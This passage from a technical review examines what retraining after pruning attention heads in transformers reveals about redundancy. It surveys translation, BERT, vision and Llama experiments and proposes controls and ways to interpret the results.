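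The randomness probably helps the network adjust to losing heads. While a gate still varies between open and closed, its head is present in some batches and absent in others, so the other weights are also trained without it. By the end of training, almost every gate was either nearly always open or nearly always closed, so Voita and colleagues could fix each one at 1 or 0 for testing. They repeated the procedure with different values of λ to get models with different numbers of heads.

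In the main experiment, only the 48 encoder heads had gates. The decoder's weights stayed frozen, so the decoder could not learn to take over the functions of the missing encoder heads. The surviving encoder heads and the encoder's feed-forward layers could still change.

On WMT data, a standard collection of translated text, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, the model kept only 4 encoder heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. Because the encoder has six layers, at least two of them had no attention heads left.

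Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads. They then trained new models from random weights, giving each layer the same number of heads as in the resulting pruned models. On WMT data, the new models scored 0.15 to 0.50 BLEU lower than the pruned ones. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with few of them. A simpler explanation may be that the pruned models trained for longer. They had completed a normal training run before the gates started to close, and the paper mentions no extra training for the new models.

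### Why ten heads is not a result about the frozen model

The other 38 heads in the original encoder may have been unused, redundant with other heads, or essential until retraining adjusted the remaining weights to replace them, so we can't conclude that the original encoder needed only 10 heads. Voita and colleagues report no score that would help distinguish these possibilities, but it would be simple to get one by applying the final gates to the original weights and testing the model without retraining. This would give F for exactly the set of heads whose removal lowered BLEU by 0.15 after retraining.

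Without that score, one rough comparison is with Michel and colleagues, who could remove only about 20 per cent of their translation heads without retraining. Retraining probably explains much of the difference, but their model was also larger, translated into French and had twice as many heads per layer. They also ranked its heads by a gradient score instead of searching for a set that works well together.

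With a good search and no retraining, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* closed 61 per cent of GPT-2 XL's gates without harming its WikiText score. Some of the advantage of trained gates over a simple ranking may therefore come from better selection of heads.

### Removing heads at random

If retraining lets the remaining weights take over almost anything, the choice of heads should hardly matter. Budhraja and colleagues tested this on a translation transformer with the same number of layers and heads as the one Voita and colleagues used. They switched off random heads of all three kinds, trained the model for 30 more passes through the data, and averaged the results over three random draws:

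| Heads removed | BLEU, English–Russian | BLEU, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| none | 29.09 | 27.95 |
| 25% | 29.59 | 28.19 |
| 50% | 29.38 | 28.02 |
| 60% | 28.94 | 27.88 |
| 75% | 28.22 | 27.49 |
| 87% | 27.47 | 26.92 |

Removing 60 per cent of the heads lowered the BLEU score by at most 0.15. Even with only one head of each kind in each layer, the loss was less than 2 BLEU.

The reported drops in BLEU are probably too small. Budhraja and colleagues do not say that they also trained the unpruned model for another 30 passes, and the model with a quarter of its heads removed beats it by 0.50 BLEU in Russian, a gain that extra training could easily explain. Comparisons among the pruned models are safer because they all had the same extra training. Going from 25 to 60 per cent of heads removed lowered BLEU by 0.65 in Russian and 0.31 in German. If extra training would also have raised the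 unpruned model's Russian score by 0.50, the true drop from removing 60 per cent of heads is 0.65, about four times the reported 0.15.

The loss in performance also depends on where the heads are removed. In other experiments on the Russian model, Budhraja and colleagues again removed 60 per cent of the heads but fixed how many to keep in each layer or for each kind of attention. The loss ranged from 0.10 to 0.61 BLEU.

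#### Important locations and important heads

Some of those experiments tested whether it matters to keep heads in supposedly important locations. Voita and colleagues had found that training tended to keep self-attention heads in the lower layers of the decoder, and encoder-decoder heads in the higher ones. Budhraja and colleagues compared models that kept most of their heads in these locations with models that lost most of their heads there. Keeping the heads there gave a better score when they removed 25, 60 or 75 per cent of all heads, and a worse one at 40 and 50 per cent. The differences ranged from 0.13 to 0.40 BLEU.

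This is good evidence that a head's layer is a poor predictor of whether a retrained model can do without it, but much weaker evidence about individual heads. At 60 per cent removal, one version kept 5, 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1 heads in the six encoder layers and the other kept 1, 1, 2, 5, 5 and 5. Both versions picked the heads within each layer at random, so any given head in the first layer had a 5/8 chance of surviving in one version and a 1/8 chance in the other.

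Voita and colleagues had claimed that particular heads, such as those that attend to the next word or link a verb to its subject, tended to be the last to be pruned. Budhraja and colleagues never compared keeping such heads with removing them. They also applied the preference for lower layers to the encoder, although Voita and colleagues had reported it only for the decoder.

The location of the removed heads did matter in BERT, which Budhraja and colleagues retrained for 10 passes. Removing every head from the six middle layers lowered accuracy on movie-review sentiment from 92.9 to 87.8 per cent, while removing every head from the top three and bottom three layers lowered it only to 92.3 per cent.

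#### Selected heads against random ones

A comparison across the two translation studies suggests that selecting individual heads does help. Budhraja and colleagues ran some of their random removals with the same total numbers of heads that Voita and colleagues had kept. The number of encoder heads was also the same, but the numbers for decoder self-attention and encoder-decoder attention were swapped. The table gives the change in English–Russian BLEU from each study's own full model:

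| Heads kept, of 144 | Selected by gates during training (Voita and colleagues) | Same layout, trained from random weights (Voita and colleagues) | Random heads, then retraining (Budhraja and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 58 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 |
| 36 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| 26 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.85 |

With 36 or more heads left, keeping random heads and retraining did about as well as training a small model from random weights. Selecting the heads during training did better than either, and its lead over random heads grew from 0.15 to 1.15 BLEU as the models got smaller. The studies used separately trained models, so small differences in BLEU mean little. Part of the lead could also come from how the heads were removed, since the gates used for selection closed gradually, while random pruning removed heads all at once.

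### Networks built from the discarded parts

Random removal usually leaves some of the most useful heads in place. Prasanna and colleagues tried to leave as few as possible. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tasks. For each task, they repeatedly removed the attention heads and whole feed-forward layers with the lowest importance scores, as long as the model kept 90 per cent of its performance. They called what was left the "good" subnetwork, and built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size from the discarded parts. The good subnetwork usually contained more than half of the model, so there were often too few discarded parts, and they added random parts of the good subnetwork to make up the difference.

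Before retraining a subnetwork, Prasanna and colleagues reset its weights to BERT's pre-trained values. The experiment therefore tests whether a pre-trained model with parts missing can learn a task, not whether a model that has already learned the task can recover after losing those parts.

After this training, subnetworks of randomly chosen parts mostly did about as well as the good ones. The bad subnetworks averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks. The study's two baselines, both older types of language model, averaged 0.66 and 0.68. A BERT pruned to the same size but started from random weights reached only 0.52, so even the parts with the lowest scores held something useful from pre-training.

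The paper's title, which calls all tickets winning, overstates how well the bad subnetworks performed. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 0.80, not far below the 0.84 that Budhraja and colleagues measured for an intact BERT. But on a paraphrase recognition test they scored 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

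Results from pruning heads alone may not carry over to pruning heads together with other parts. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, without retraining, BERT kept 90 per cent of its performance with about 22 per cent of its heads. When they also pruned feed-forward layers, it needed about 49 per cent of its heads. Intact feed-forward layers seem to make many heads less necessary.

### The same pruned model before and after training

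Testing the same pruned model before and after retraining is the most direct way to see what retraining does. Gabetni and colleagues did this with BERT and with a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. The vision transformer had 12 layers of 12 heads and sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet or the 100 categories of CIFAR-100.

Two methods were used to choose which heads to remove. The gradient method estimates how strongly the loss depends on each head's weights and removes the lowest-ranked heads in every layer. The trial method switches off each remaining head in turn, permanently removes the one whose absence leaves the model with the highest score, and repeats until enough heads are gone. That score is the average of two others, one for accuracy and one for telling familiar kinds of input from unfamiliar ones.

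| Model and data | Heads kept per layer, on average | How chosen | Intact accuracy | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 8 of 12 | gradient | 80.67% | 66.46% | 80.68% |
| | | trial | 80.67% | 73.61% | 80.22% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 10 of 12 | gradient | 92.15% | 86.52% | 91.59% |
| | | trial | 92.15% | 91.15% | 91.67% |
| BERT, movie reviews | 6 of 12 | gradient | 92.55% | 90.60% | 92.43% |
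| | | trial | 92.55% | 91.74% | 92.78% |

The first row is a real result like the one in the invented case C. Removing a third of the heads immediately lowered performance by 14 percentage points, and retraining restored all 14.

On ImageNet, the order of the two methods also reversed after retraining. The trial method did half as much immediate damage as the gradient method, but finished slightly further behind the intact model. The two methods' selections overlapped by only 25 per cent, so quite different sets of heads led to nearly the same final accuracy. The trial method stayed ahead in the other two comparisons, though on the movie reviews its lead over the intact BERT was two of the 872 test examples.

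Li and colleagues found a similar reversal when they fixed heads' attention patterns instead of removing the heads. Each chosen head still moved information between positions, but used the same attention weights for every text. Fixing one set of 36 heads halfway through pretraining immediately raised perplexity by 4.1 per cent, and fixing another set raised it by 5.1 per cent. After 2,500 further updates, the increases were 0.79 and 0.67 per cent. The set that had raised perplexity less at first now raised it more, although the two sets shared 23 heads. This was a single training run, and fixing a head's pattern is not the same as removing the head. Still, both experiments suggest that the heads whose removal does the least damage to a frozen model may not be the best ones to remove before retraining.

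#### Was anything still missing?

The full recovery on ImageNet does not mean that R was zero. After pruning, the model trained for up to six times as many steps as the intact one had, with stronger random distortions of the training images. Gabetni and colleagues did not give the intact model the same extra training. On deliberately corrupted photographs, the retrained model chosen by the gradient method was more accurate than the intact one, at 55.0 against 53.5 per cent, which may be due to the distortions used in training.

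Accuracy can also miss damage that remains after retraining. Once retrained, the same model was as accurate as the intact one, but its average loss was 0.79, compared with 0.71. The higher loss could reflect remaining damage, or it could be a side effect of the label smoothing used in retraining. Label smoothing teaches a model not to be fully confident in any answer, so it can raise the measured loss even in an undamaged model. Retraining an unpruned model in the same way would help to separate these explanations.

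### Llama models with little retraining

Salim and colleagues measured recovery in current language models, but with much less training. They removed attention heads and channels of the feed-forward layers together, so their results are not about heads alone. They chose what to remove by scoring each part with a gradient method on 32 text samples.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the ability to follow instructions failed first. Removing 30 per cent of the parts lowered its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, from 0.74 to 0.41, and largely destroyed its ability to produce correctly structured data. Scores on knowledge and reasoning fell more slowly and were still above half their original level with 50 per cent removed, while basic language modelling lasted longest.

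Some of the lost accuracy on other tests came from degenerate responses. Salim and colleagues called a response degenerate if it was so repetitive that it compressed to less than 30 per cent of its length, or if a single three-word sequence made up more than half of it. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the share of degenerate responses rose from 0.3 per cent in the intact model to 27 per cent at 50 per cent pruning. One pruned model, asked for a person's age, produced a long string of threes added together.

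Salim and colleagues conclude that much of the drop reflects a failure to respond coherently, not lost knowledge. This explains a substantial part of the drop, but degenerate responses made up only 30 per cent of the failures at this level of pruning. The other 70 per cent were coherent enough to pass the test but still wrong. The test detects only repetition, so it could miss answers that are varied but meaningless.

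For the recovery stage, they trained the pruned model to imitate a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. They also gave the same training to the unpruned model, which provides the comparison that R requires. The following scores are from their main experiment, with 50 per cent of the parts removed, samples of mathematics problems used to choose them, and general instructions used for the recovery training:

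| Model | GSM8K | Instruction following | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.656 |
| Intact, with the same extra training | 0.720 | 0.748 | 0.651 |
| Pruned | 0.196 | 0.309 | 0.283 |
| Pruned, then trained | 0.177 | 0.403 | 0.312 |
| Trained, then pruned | 0.201 | 0.334 | 0.289 |

Pruning lowered the overall average by 0.373. After retraining, the pruned model was still 0.339 behind the unpruned model that had received the same training. Instruction following improved noticeably, but mathematics did not improve at all. The last row helps show how much of the gain was adaptation to the missing parts, because that model was trained before pruning and could not adapt to their absence. Training before pruning raised the instruction-following score by only 0.025, compared with 0.094 for training afterwards.

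The text used to choose what to remove mattered far more than this amount of retraining. With only 10 per cent of the parts removed, the GSM8K score was 0.708 when the choice was based on mathematics problems and 0.187 when it was based on books. After the model pruned using books was retrained on mathematics problems, it scored 0.156. It might still relearn the skill with more training, since 1.5 million tokens is very little and each update changed the weights only slightly.

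#### Rankings that go out of date

Salim and colleagues also rescored the importance of the surviving parts after pruning but before retraining. With 10 per cent of the parts removed, the new ranking within each layer was almost the same as the old one, with a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98. With 50 per cent removed, the correlation fell to 0.69 to 0.77. The parts at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, and those in the middle moved most.

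A ranking made on the intact model therefore becomes less reliable as pruning continues, which is a good reason to remove heads in small steps and rescore the rest after each step. Removal alone changes the importance scores, so an experimenter who compares scores from before pruning with scores from after retraining cannot attribute the whole change to retraining.

### Removing heads before or during pretraining

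Li and colleagues ran some of the best-controlled experiments on retraining. Their pruned and unpruned models continued from the same checkpoint, on the same data in the same order, and they ran most of the comparisons three times. The language models had 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Halfway through 5,000 training updates, the researchers removed the heads whose attention patterns varied least from text to text. Final perplexity was 0.8 per cent higher than the unpruned model's when they removed a quarter of the heads, and 3.0 per cent higher when they removed half. In a single run with a 1-billion-parameter model, removing a quarter of the heads, chosen by a gradient score, raised perplexity by 0.7 per cent.

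These figures compare models that trained on the same number of tokens. A pruned model is also faster, so it can process more text in the same time. When Li and colleagues gave the models equal training time instead, the performance loss from removing half the heads fell to 1.0 per cent, and the loss from removing a quarter fell to 0.1 per cent, less than the standard error of 0.17. Equal time may matter most to an engineer, but equal tokens is the better test of whether the network can do without the heads, since extra data can hide a loss.

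Removing the heads later made recovery harder. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models for all 5,000 updates, removed a quarter of the heads by the same criterion, and trained for 2,500 more. These models had as many updates to adapt as those pruned at the midpoint, but their perplexity ended 2.0 per cent above that of the unpruned models, compared with 0.8 per cent for those pruned at the midpoint. The network may have come to depend more on these heads by the end of the original training. But the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, had also dropped to about a sixth of its midpoint value, which could have limited recovery too.

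The choice of heads still mattered after this much training. When Li and colleagues chose them by a gradient score like that of Michel and colleagues, late removal reduced performance by 1.3 per cent instead of 2.0.

In one run, they also trained a network without the selected heads from the start. They had identified these heads in a trained model, so nobody could have known the layout in advance. After 7,500 updates, the network's perplexity was 22.68. Removing the heads after 5,000 of the 7,500 updates gave 23.05 in the same run, and the unpruned models averaged 22.56. Starting without the heads therefore avoided about three quarters of the increase in perplexity from removing them late.

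Voita and colleagues had found the opposite, with pruned models beating those trained from random weights. A likely reason is that their pruned models had apparently trained for longer in total, while Li and colleagues gave both networks 7,500 updates. The network pruned late therefore had only the last third of its training, at a low learning rate, to adjust. When a network recovers poorly after late pruning, as in the invented case D, a network of the same shape trained without those heads from the start might still have learned the task almost as well.

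## How to find out where the lost function went during retraining

Suppose GPT-2 small loses its name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output in the IOI task, and regains its score after further training. Other heads may have learned to copy the name, or the network may have found a different way of picking it out. It may also have learned to answer without comparing the names. For example, if the training prompts put the right name first, it could simply always give the first name. Or perhaps removing the heads hurt the score mainly by changing the scale of the residual stream, and training only had to correct for that.

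Each explanation predicts something different about the retrained network:

| Explanation | Direct test of the function | Roles of the surviving heads | Removing heads from the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other heads took over | passes | some now do what the lost heads did | these heads matter much more than before |
| The network uses another method | passes | none does what the lost heads did | components with different roles matter more |
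| The network solves the task without the function | fails once the shortcut is blocked | none does what the lost heads did | components that carry the shortcut matter more |
| Training corrected a mismatch | passes | much as before | the same components matter as before |

In the IOI example, we block the shortcut by testing the network on prompts that put the wrong name first. Several explanations can each account for part of the recovery.

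### Controls for a retraining experiment

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Score of the pruned model before retraining | that the removal did no harm, so there was nothing to recover |
| The same extra training for the unpruned model | that training alone raised the score or changed the heads' roles |
| Removal of equally many random heads | that losing any heads of that number has the same effect |
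| Freezing part of the network | that the frozen weights learned the function |
| Scores throughout retraining | that a slow relearning passes for a quick correction |
| Several runs with different random seeds | that the function's new location was an accident of one run |
| A direct test of the function | that the overall score recovered without it |
| A second removal, from the retrained model | that the apparent replacements are not in use |

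Heads can change roles during training even when no head has been removed. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned an intact GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. If head 9.9 had been removed before training, the same change would have looked like 10.10 replacing it. Researchers therefore need to give an unpruned model the same training to check whether a change would have happened without pruning.

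How much heads' roles drift seems to depend on the model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that heads join and leave the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M during ordinary training, while the circuit's algorithm stays much the same. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads in a model with only 14 million parameters kept their role throughout training.

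#### What the recovery curve can show

Singh and colleagues give a reason to look at the shape of the recovery. In some of their training runs, they supplied finished parts of the induction circuit. When they fixed a head's attention on the right label, the network only had to learn to copy that label, and the loss fell smoothly from the start. In runs where the network had to learn everything, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

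A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let three parts of a circuit have strengths a, b and c, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². The slope of the loss with respect to a is

−(1 − abc) · bc

If b and c are already 1 and a is 0.1, the slope is −0.9, so a improves at once. If all three are 0.1, the slope is about −0.01, ninety times smaller, so none of the parts can improve quickly until the others have.

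If a function recovers immediately and smoothly, retraining is probably rescaling or reconnecting existing parts. A plateau followed by a jump suggests the network had to build several parts together. The curve must show the score on the function itself, because overall loss averages over many skills and can hide the plateau.

#### Several runs and a second removal

Singh and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict which head will take on a function. When they trained models with only one second-layer head each, the model with Head 3 learned fastest, and Head 3 was also the strongest when all eight heads trained together. But Head 1, the second strongest in the full network, was the third slowest when trained alone. If a lost function ends up in the same head in every retraining run, the network's weights before retraining probably already favored that head, whereas if the head varies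 between runs, several had the capacity for the function.

Researchers can find candidates for a second removal with activation patching, in which they copy a head's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how much the answer changes. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did this before and after pruning, on a year-comparison task. Head 9.1 had a larger effect in the pruned model, apparently because it did more of the task as other heads failed. When the remaining weights are unchanged, a shift like this is self-repair, so researchers have to repeat the measurement after retraining to see what training added.

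The second removal then compares the same head in four models. The numbers here are invented:

| Model | Fall in logit difference when head X is removed |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 |
| Original after the same extra training | 0.2 |
| Pruned, before retraining | 0.3 |
| Pruned and retrained | 1.4 |

Head X already compensated slightly for the pruned heads before retraining, and ordinary training made it slightly more important. Both effects are far too small to explain the 1.4 in the last row, so most of X's new importance came from training without the pruned heads. A small number in that row would be harder to interpret, because other heads in the retrained network could be compensating for X.

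### Was it only a mismatch?

The size of the initial drop is a poor guide to how much a network has to relearn. In *Small LLMs* (2026), one model pruned by half was practically useless, with a perplexity of 24,687 on web text. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it did about as well as models pruned by half with other methods. The paper's explanation is that the choice of what to remove had left the residual stream badly conditioned. That would make the damage a mismatch, but the model could also have relearned a great deal in 50 billion tokens.

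Restricting what retraining can change gives better evidence. *PERP* (2023) removed individual weights from the language model OPT-2.7B and then retrained only its biases, the constants added inside each layer, which make up 0.03 per cent of its parameters. This recovered most of the lost performance, as did retraining only the layer normalisation parameters, which make up 0.01 per cent. Adjusting so few parameters can do little to build new functions, so much of the damage was probably a mismatch between the remaining parts of the model.

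The same test would take little compute to run on heads. A researcher would retrain only these few parameters in one copy of the pruned model and all parameters in another. The difference between the two copies' scores would show how much of the recovery needed more extensive retraining. The separation would not be perfect, because changing biases can also redirect attention or activate previously inactive neurons.

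Pruned models can recover some lost answers without any retraining. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined 560 questions that a pruned model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When the model instead sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was correct for 30.2 per cent of the questions. The rate was about half that when the intact model did the same with the questions it had got wrong. The paper concludes that pruning often makes the right answer less likely without erasing it. Comparing the two models partly controls for lucky guesses, but the questions the intact model gets wrong are probably harder.

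*Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023) treats the knowledge a compressed model seems to have lost as only displaced if better prompts restore performance, and as forgotten if restoring it takes new trainable weights. The first criterion is reasonable, but the second is doubtful because new weights can also redirect a network to knowledge it still has.

### What happened to the surviving heads

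Voita and colleagues made the most direct observation of functions moving between heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90 per cent of the time. They called a head syntactic if it found a word's grammatical partner, such as the subject of a verb, clearly more often than guessing from the most common distance between the two would.

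Voita and colleagues' model for film subtitles still had all the roles they had identified when 17 of its 48 encoder heads remained. As they pruned more heads, some positional heads started to track grammatical relations as well, which they describe as functions "drifting" to other heads.

This is good evidence that the surviving heads attended differently, but weaker evidence that they replaced the lost ones, because the labels describe where a head attends, which may differ from what the network uses it for. A head can also gain a label when its score rises only slightly above the threshold. And the encoder's feed-forward layers, which kept training, may have learned some of the lost functions instead. Voita and colleagues could have removed the newly syntactic heads and checked whether the translations then contained more grammatical errors, but they don't report doing so. They also don't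 report whether heads in an unpruned model changed in the same way when trained for equally long.

Budhraja and colleagues removed heads from BERT, trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured how much each surviving head's query, key and value weights had changed. Heads close to the removed ones had not changed more than others, and the average changes in any two layers differed by less than 10 per cent. They conclude that the surviving heads compensated roughly equally for the removed ones.

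Measuring how much each head's weights changed during retraining does not establish where the lost function went. Two heads can change by the same amount even if one learns a new role and the other behaves almost as before. Some of the change would also have happened without pruning, because BERT was training on the task. And the Adam family of optimisers, usually used to train BERT, scales each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, which tends to make changes similar across a network. A more informative test would compare each head's change with its change in an unpruned model after the same training, and then remove the heads that stand out.

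### Removed concepts that returned in other neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) followed a removed concept through retraining in much more detail in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, though they studied neurons, not attention heads. They trained three small language models to recognise the names of people, places and organisations. They then zeroed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, and retrained each model on the same task.

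After pruning, DistilBERT's average F1 score over three runs fell from 0.937 to 0.034. An F1 score of 1 means the model finds every name and makes no false reports. Retraining for two passes through the data brought it back to 0.915, and eight passes brought it to 0.928. More of the neurons most responsive to place names were now in earlier layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22 to 9 per cent, while layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 per cent.

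Many neurons that began responding to place names after retraining had already responded to similar concepts. One neuron in DistilBERT responded to words such as "Egyptian" and "Bronze" before retraining, and also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" afterwards. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were "primed" for relearning, but they warn that the relationship between old and new concepts is not clear.

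Part of the shift between layers would appear even if the network had relearned nothing, because the study scores neurons by rank, and removing the top half raises the rank of those that remain.

As a control, removing half of DistilGPT2's neurons at random lowered its F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385, so the place-name neurons were less important for the task than an average set of the same size. After eight passes of retraining, the model without them reached 0.507, well above its original score. The original model had probably not finished learning, so the comparison also needs an unpruned model trained for eight more passes.

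The removal severely damaged DistilBERT's performance, but the damage was not specific to places. The F1 score fell by 94.9 per cent for place names and by 96 per cent for all names together. The experiment shows that a network can quickly relearn a task after losing half its neurons, but it is therefore less convincing as evidence that a particular concept moved from one set of neurons to another.

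### Heads that researchers damaged or reset

Chhabra and colleagues damaged the IOI circuit without removing any of it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on prompts in which the repeated name was the answer, so that "John gave a drink to" ended with "John". After five passes, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Name mover 9.9 now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed it.

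Chhabra and colleagues then trained the damaged model on correct prompts. Head 9.9 and the other heads returned to their old roles, with stronger effects than before, and a few new components joined the circuit. The recovered circuit alone reproduced 96 per cent of the full model's logit difference, and 95 per cent after a different kind of damage.

The heads' weights were still there, and training needed to change them only to a limited extent to restore their function. Training can't restore a removed head this way. The experiment suggests that training tends to reuse existing structure when it can, but it can't show where a function goes when its heads are gone. Comparing these results with those from removing the same heads and retraining on the same prompts would be informative, particularly since head 10.10 seems ready to become a name mover.

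#### Collapsed heads in BLOOM

In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Palmer Schallon reset and retrained attention heads in BLOOM-1b7, which has 384 heads. More than a third of them had collapsed, meaning that over half of their attention went to the first token. Schallon gave the collapsed heads random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero, and trained only these heads. After two rounds, 379 of the model's heads attended normally. Training without the reset restored normal attention in none of the collapsed heads after 15 passes.

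Schallon concludes that collapsed heads are dormant, not redundant. The perplexity results are mixed (lower is better):

| Model | 12 varied test prompts | 50 texts from C4, a collection of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original BLOOM-1b7 | 21.45 | 32.42 |
| Heads reset, then trained on a selected corpus | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Heads reset, then trained on C4 | 29.59 | 29.30 |

Only the model trained on C4 improved, and only on other C4 texts. Both models got worse on the varied prompts. Schallon plausibly attributes this decline to specialisation in the training text, but specialisation could also explain the improvement on C4. Comparing the C4-trained model with one given the same training without the reset would show how much the revived heads added, but Schallon reports no perplexity for such a model.

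The experiment shows that these places in the network can learn to attend to something other than the first token, which is evidence of spare capacity. It can't show whether the old heads had a hidden function, because the reset destroyed their query, key and value weights. The word "dormant" therefore describes the places better than the heads that occupied them.

One further run gives a rough idea of what the old heads contributed. A reset head's output weights start at zero, so before training the model scores the same as if the heads had been removed without retraining. Schallon reset 126 heads, most of them collapsed but 14 clearly healthy, and training perplexity rose from 16.99 to 19.25. Some of the old heads were therefore contributing, though perhaps mainly the healthy ones. Within ten updates, perplexity was below its original level again. This was probably too quick for the new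 heads to have learned elaborate roles, and the model may simply have been adapting to the style of the corpus.

The BLOOM experiment also shows that freezing a head's weights prevents it from learning a new function, but not from behaving differently. After training on the selected corpus, 76 of about 200 frozen heads had changed the share of their attention on the first token by more than five percentage points, because the revived heads had changed their inputs.

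### Retraining without practising the function

Most retraining data contains examples of the lost function, so a network can learn it again. A recovered score therefore isn't enough to tell how much of the function had survived in the remaining weights. Even extensive general training doesn't always restore an ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public Llama model that had many of its layers removed and was then trained at large scale to imitate the original. The pruned model kept only 49.2 per cent of the original's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Its developers reported better results after further training that included mathematics and code. The paper treats this case as suggestive, because the model differs in several ways from those in its own experiments.

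A stronger design leaves the function out of the retraining data and tests for it afterwards. Deeb and Roger (2024) used a similar idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to study unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn facts such as the years of major events, then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so correct answers about the remaining facts must come largely from information still in the weights.

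For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The unlearning methods had therefore mostly hidden the facts. To check that the retraining itself was not teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger repeated it with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen them. Accuracy reached only 31.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options.

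They also tested whether the method can find information known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then hid the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent. Retraining raised it to 83 per cent, which shows that the method can detect hidden information. Failing to recover information is weaker evidence that it is gone, because if a model hides each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts may not uncover the others.

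#### The same design with attention heads

A limited literature search found no study that did this with attention heads. Copying repeated sequences would be a good function to start with because researchers can test it on random tokens. They would remove the induction heads and retrain the model on text where copying never helps. Ordinary text is full of repetition, so they would have to filter it heavily or exclude from the loss every token an induction head could have predicted.

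The experiment needs two comparison models with the same retraining. One is the unpruned model, which might lose some of its copying ability simply because it no longer practises it. The other is a model that has never learned to copy, in case the filtered text still teaches the skill indirectly. If P, U and N are the copying scores of the pruned, unpruned and never-trained models after retraining, then

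share of the function that returned = (P − N) / (U − N)

With invented scores of P = 0.75, U = 0.90 and N = 0.30, the share (P − N)/(U − N) is 0.45/0.60, or 75 per cent. Most of the ability would have returned without practice, so the remaining weights must have kept much of what copying requires. The copying score just before retraining shows how much was already working. If the share were close to zero while the model's general loss recovered, that recovery would not have depended on copying.

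In the second case, researchers could add training text in which copying helps prediction, then compare how fast the pruned model and the never-trained model learn to copy. If the pruned model learned faster, parts of the old circuit were probably still useful. Similar speeds would suggest that the pruned model was building the function from scratch.

It is harder to hold part of a function out of retraining than to hold out a set of facts. Deeb and Roger point out that an ability such as programming doesn't divide neatly into independent pieces, because practising one part improves the others. Factual recall might be easier to test. Researchers could remove heads that help to retrieve facts, retrain the model on the capitals of countries, and test it on which sports particular people play. If its answers about sports also recovered, that would suggest that the facts had stayed in the network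 and that the model had relearned how to retrieve them.

Related experiments suggest that such a test could give clear results. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance that unlearning had suppressed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed individual weights linked to harmful behaviour, then trained the model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour. The pruned model learned the narrow behaviour as well as an unpruned one, but the behaviour spread less to other areas. A test on the training task alone would have shown no difference.

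*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) disabled some of a language model's expert modules to imitate two language disorders, retrained the model on everyday dialogue, and used a separate test for each disorder. But everyday dialogue exercises both grammar and meaning, so the recovered abilities could have come from the new training data.

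## Which conclusions each pruning result supports

Papers on pruning often call a removable head "redundant", "unimportant" or "dispensable". Each of these words can be read in at least six ways, and most pruning results support only one or two of those readings.

| Claim about a head | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes nothing on these inputs | On the text tested, its output makes no useful difference, either directly or through later components | No direct effect, and no harm from removing it even with possible substitutes off or held fixed |
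| It is not needed for this output | The trained network does about as well without it | Little harm without retraining |
| It has a duplicate | Another component of the trained network does the same job, or takes it over at once | Excess damage from removing both, and evidence that both do the same thing |
| It does a job the task can do without | A network can do the task well with nothing in it doing that job | A good score after retraining, although a direct test finds that the job is gone |
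| It does a job others can learn | Other components can take the job over once their weights change | Harm at first, then a good score after retraining, and a direct test that finds the job still done |
| It has no function | It contributes nothing on any text the model might meet | Nothing fully proves this, but finding no contribution on many kinds of text makes it more likely |

If a head has no function, it contributes nothing on the inputs tested, and if it contributes nothing there, it is not needed for the output. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, removing the three name movers in GPT-2 small does little harm, even though they directly contribute nearly all of the logit difference.

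After a head is pruned, other parts of the network may do its job because they already could, or because they learned to during retraining. These cases are easy to confuse, but the head had a duplicate only in the first case. Only experiments with the weights frozen can identify a duplicate, because retraining can teach other parts the job.

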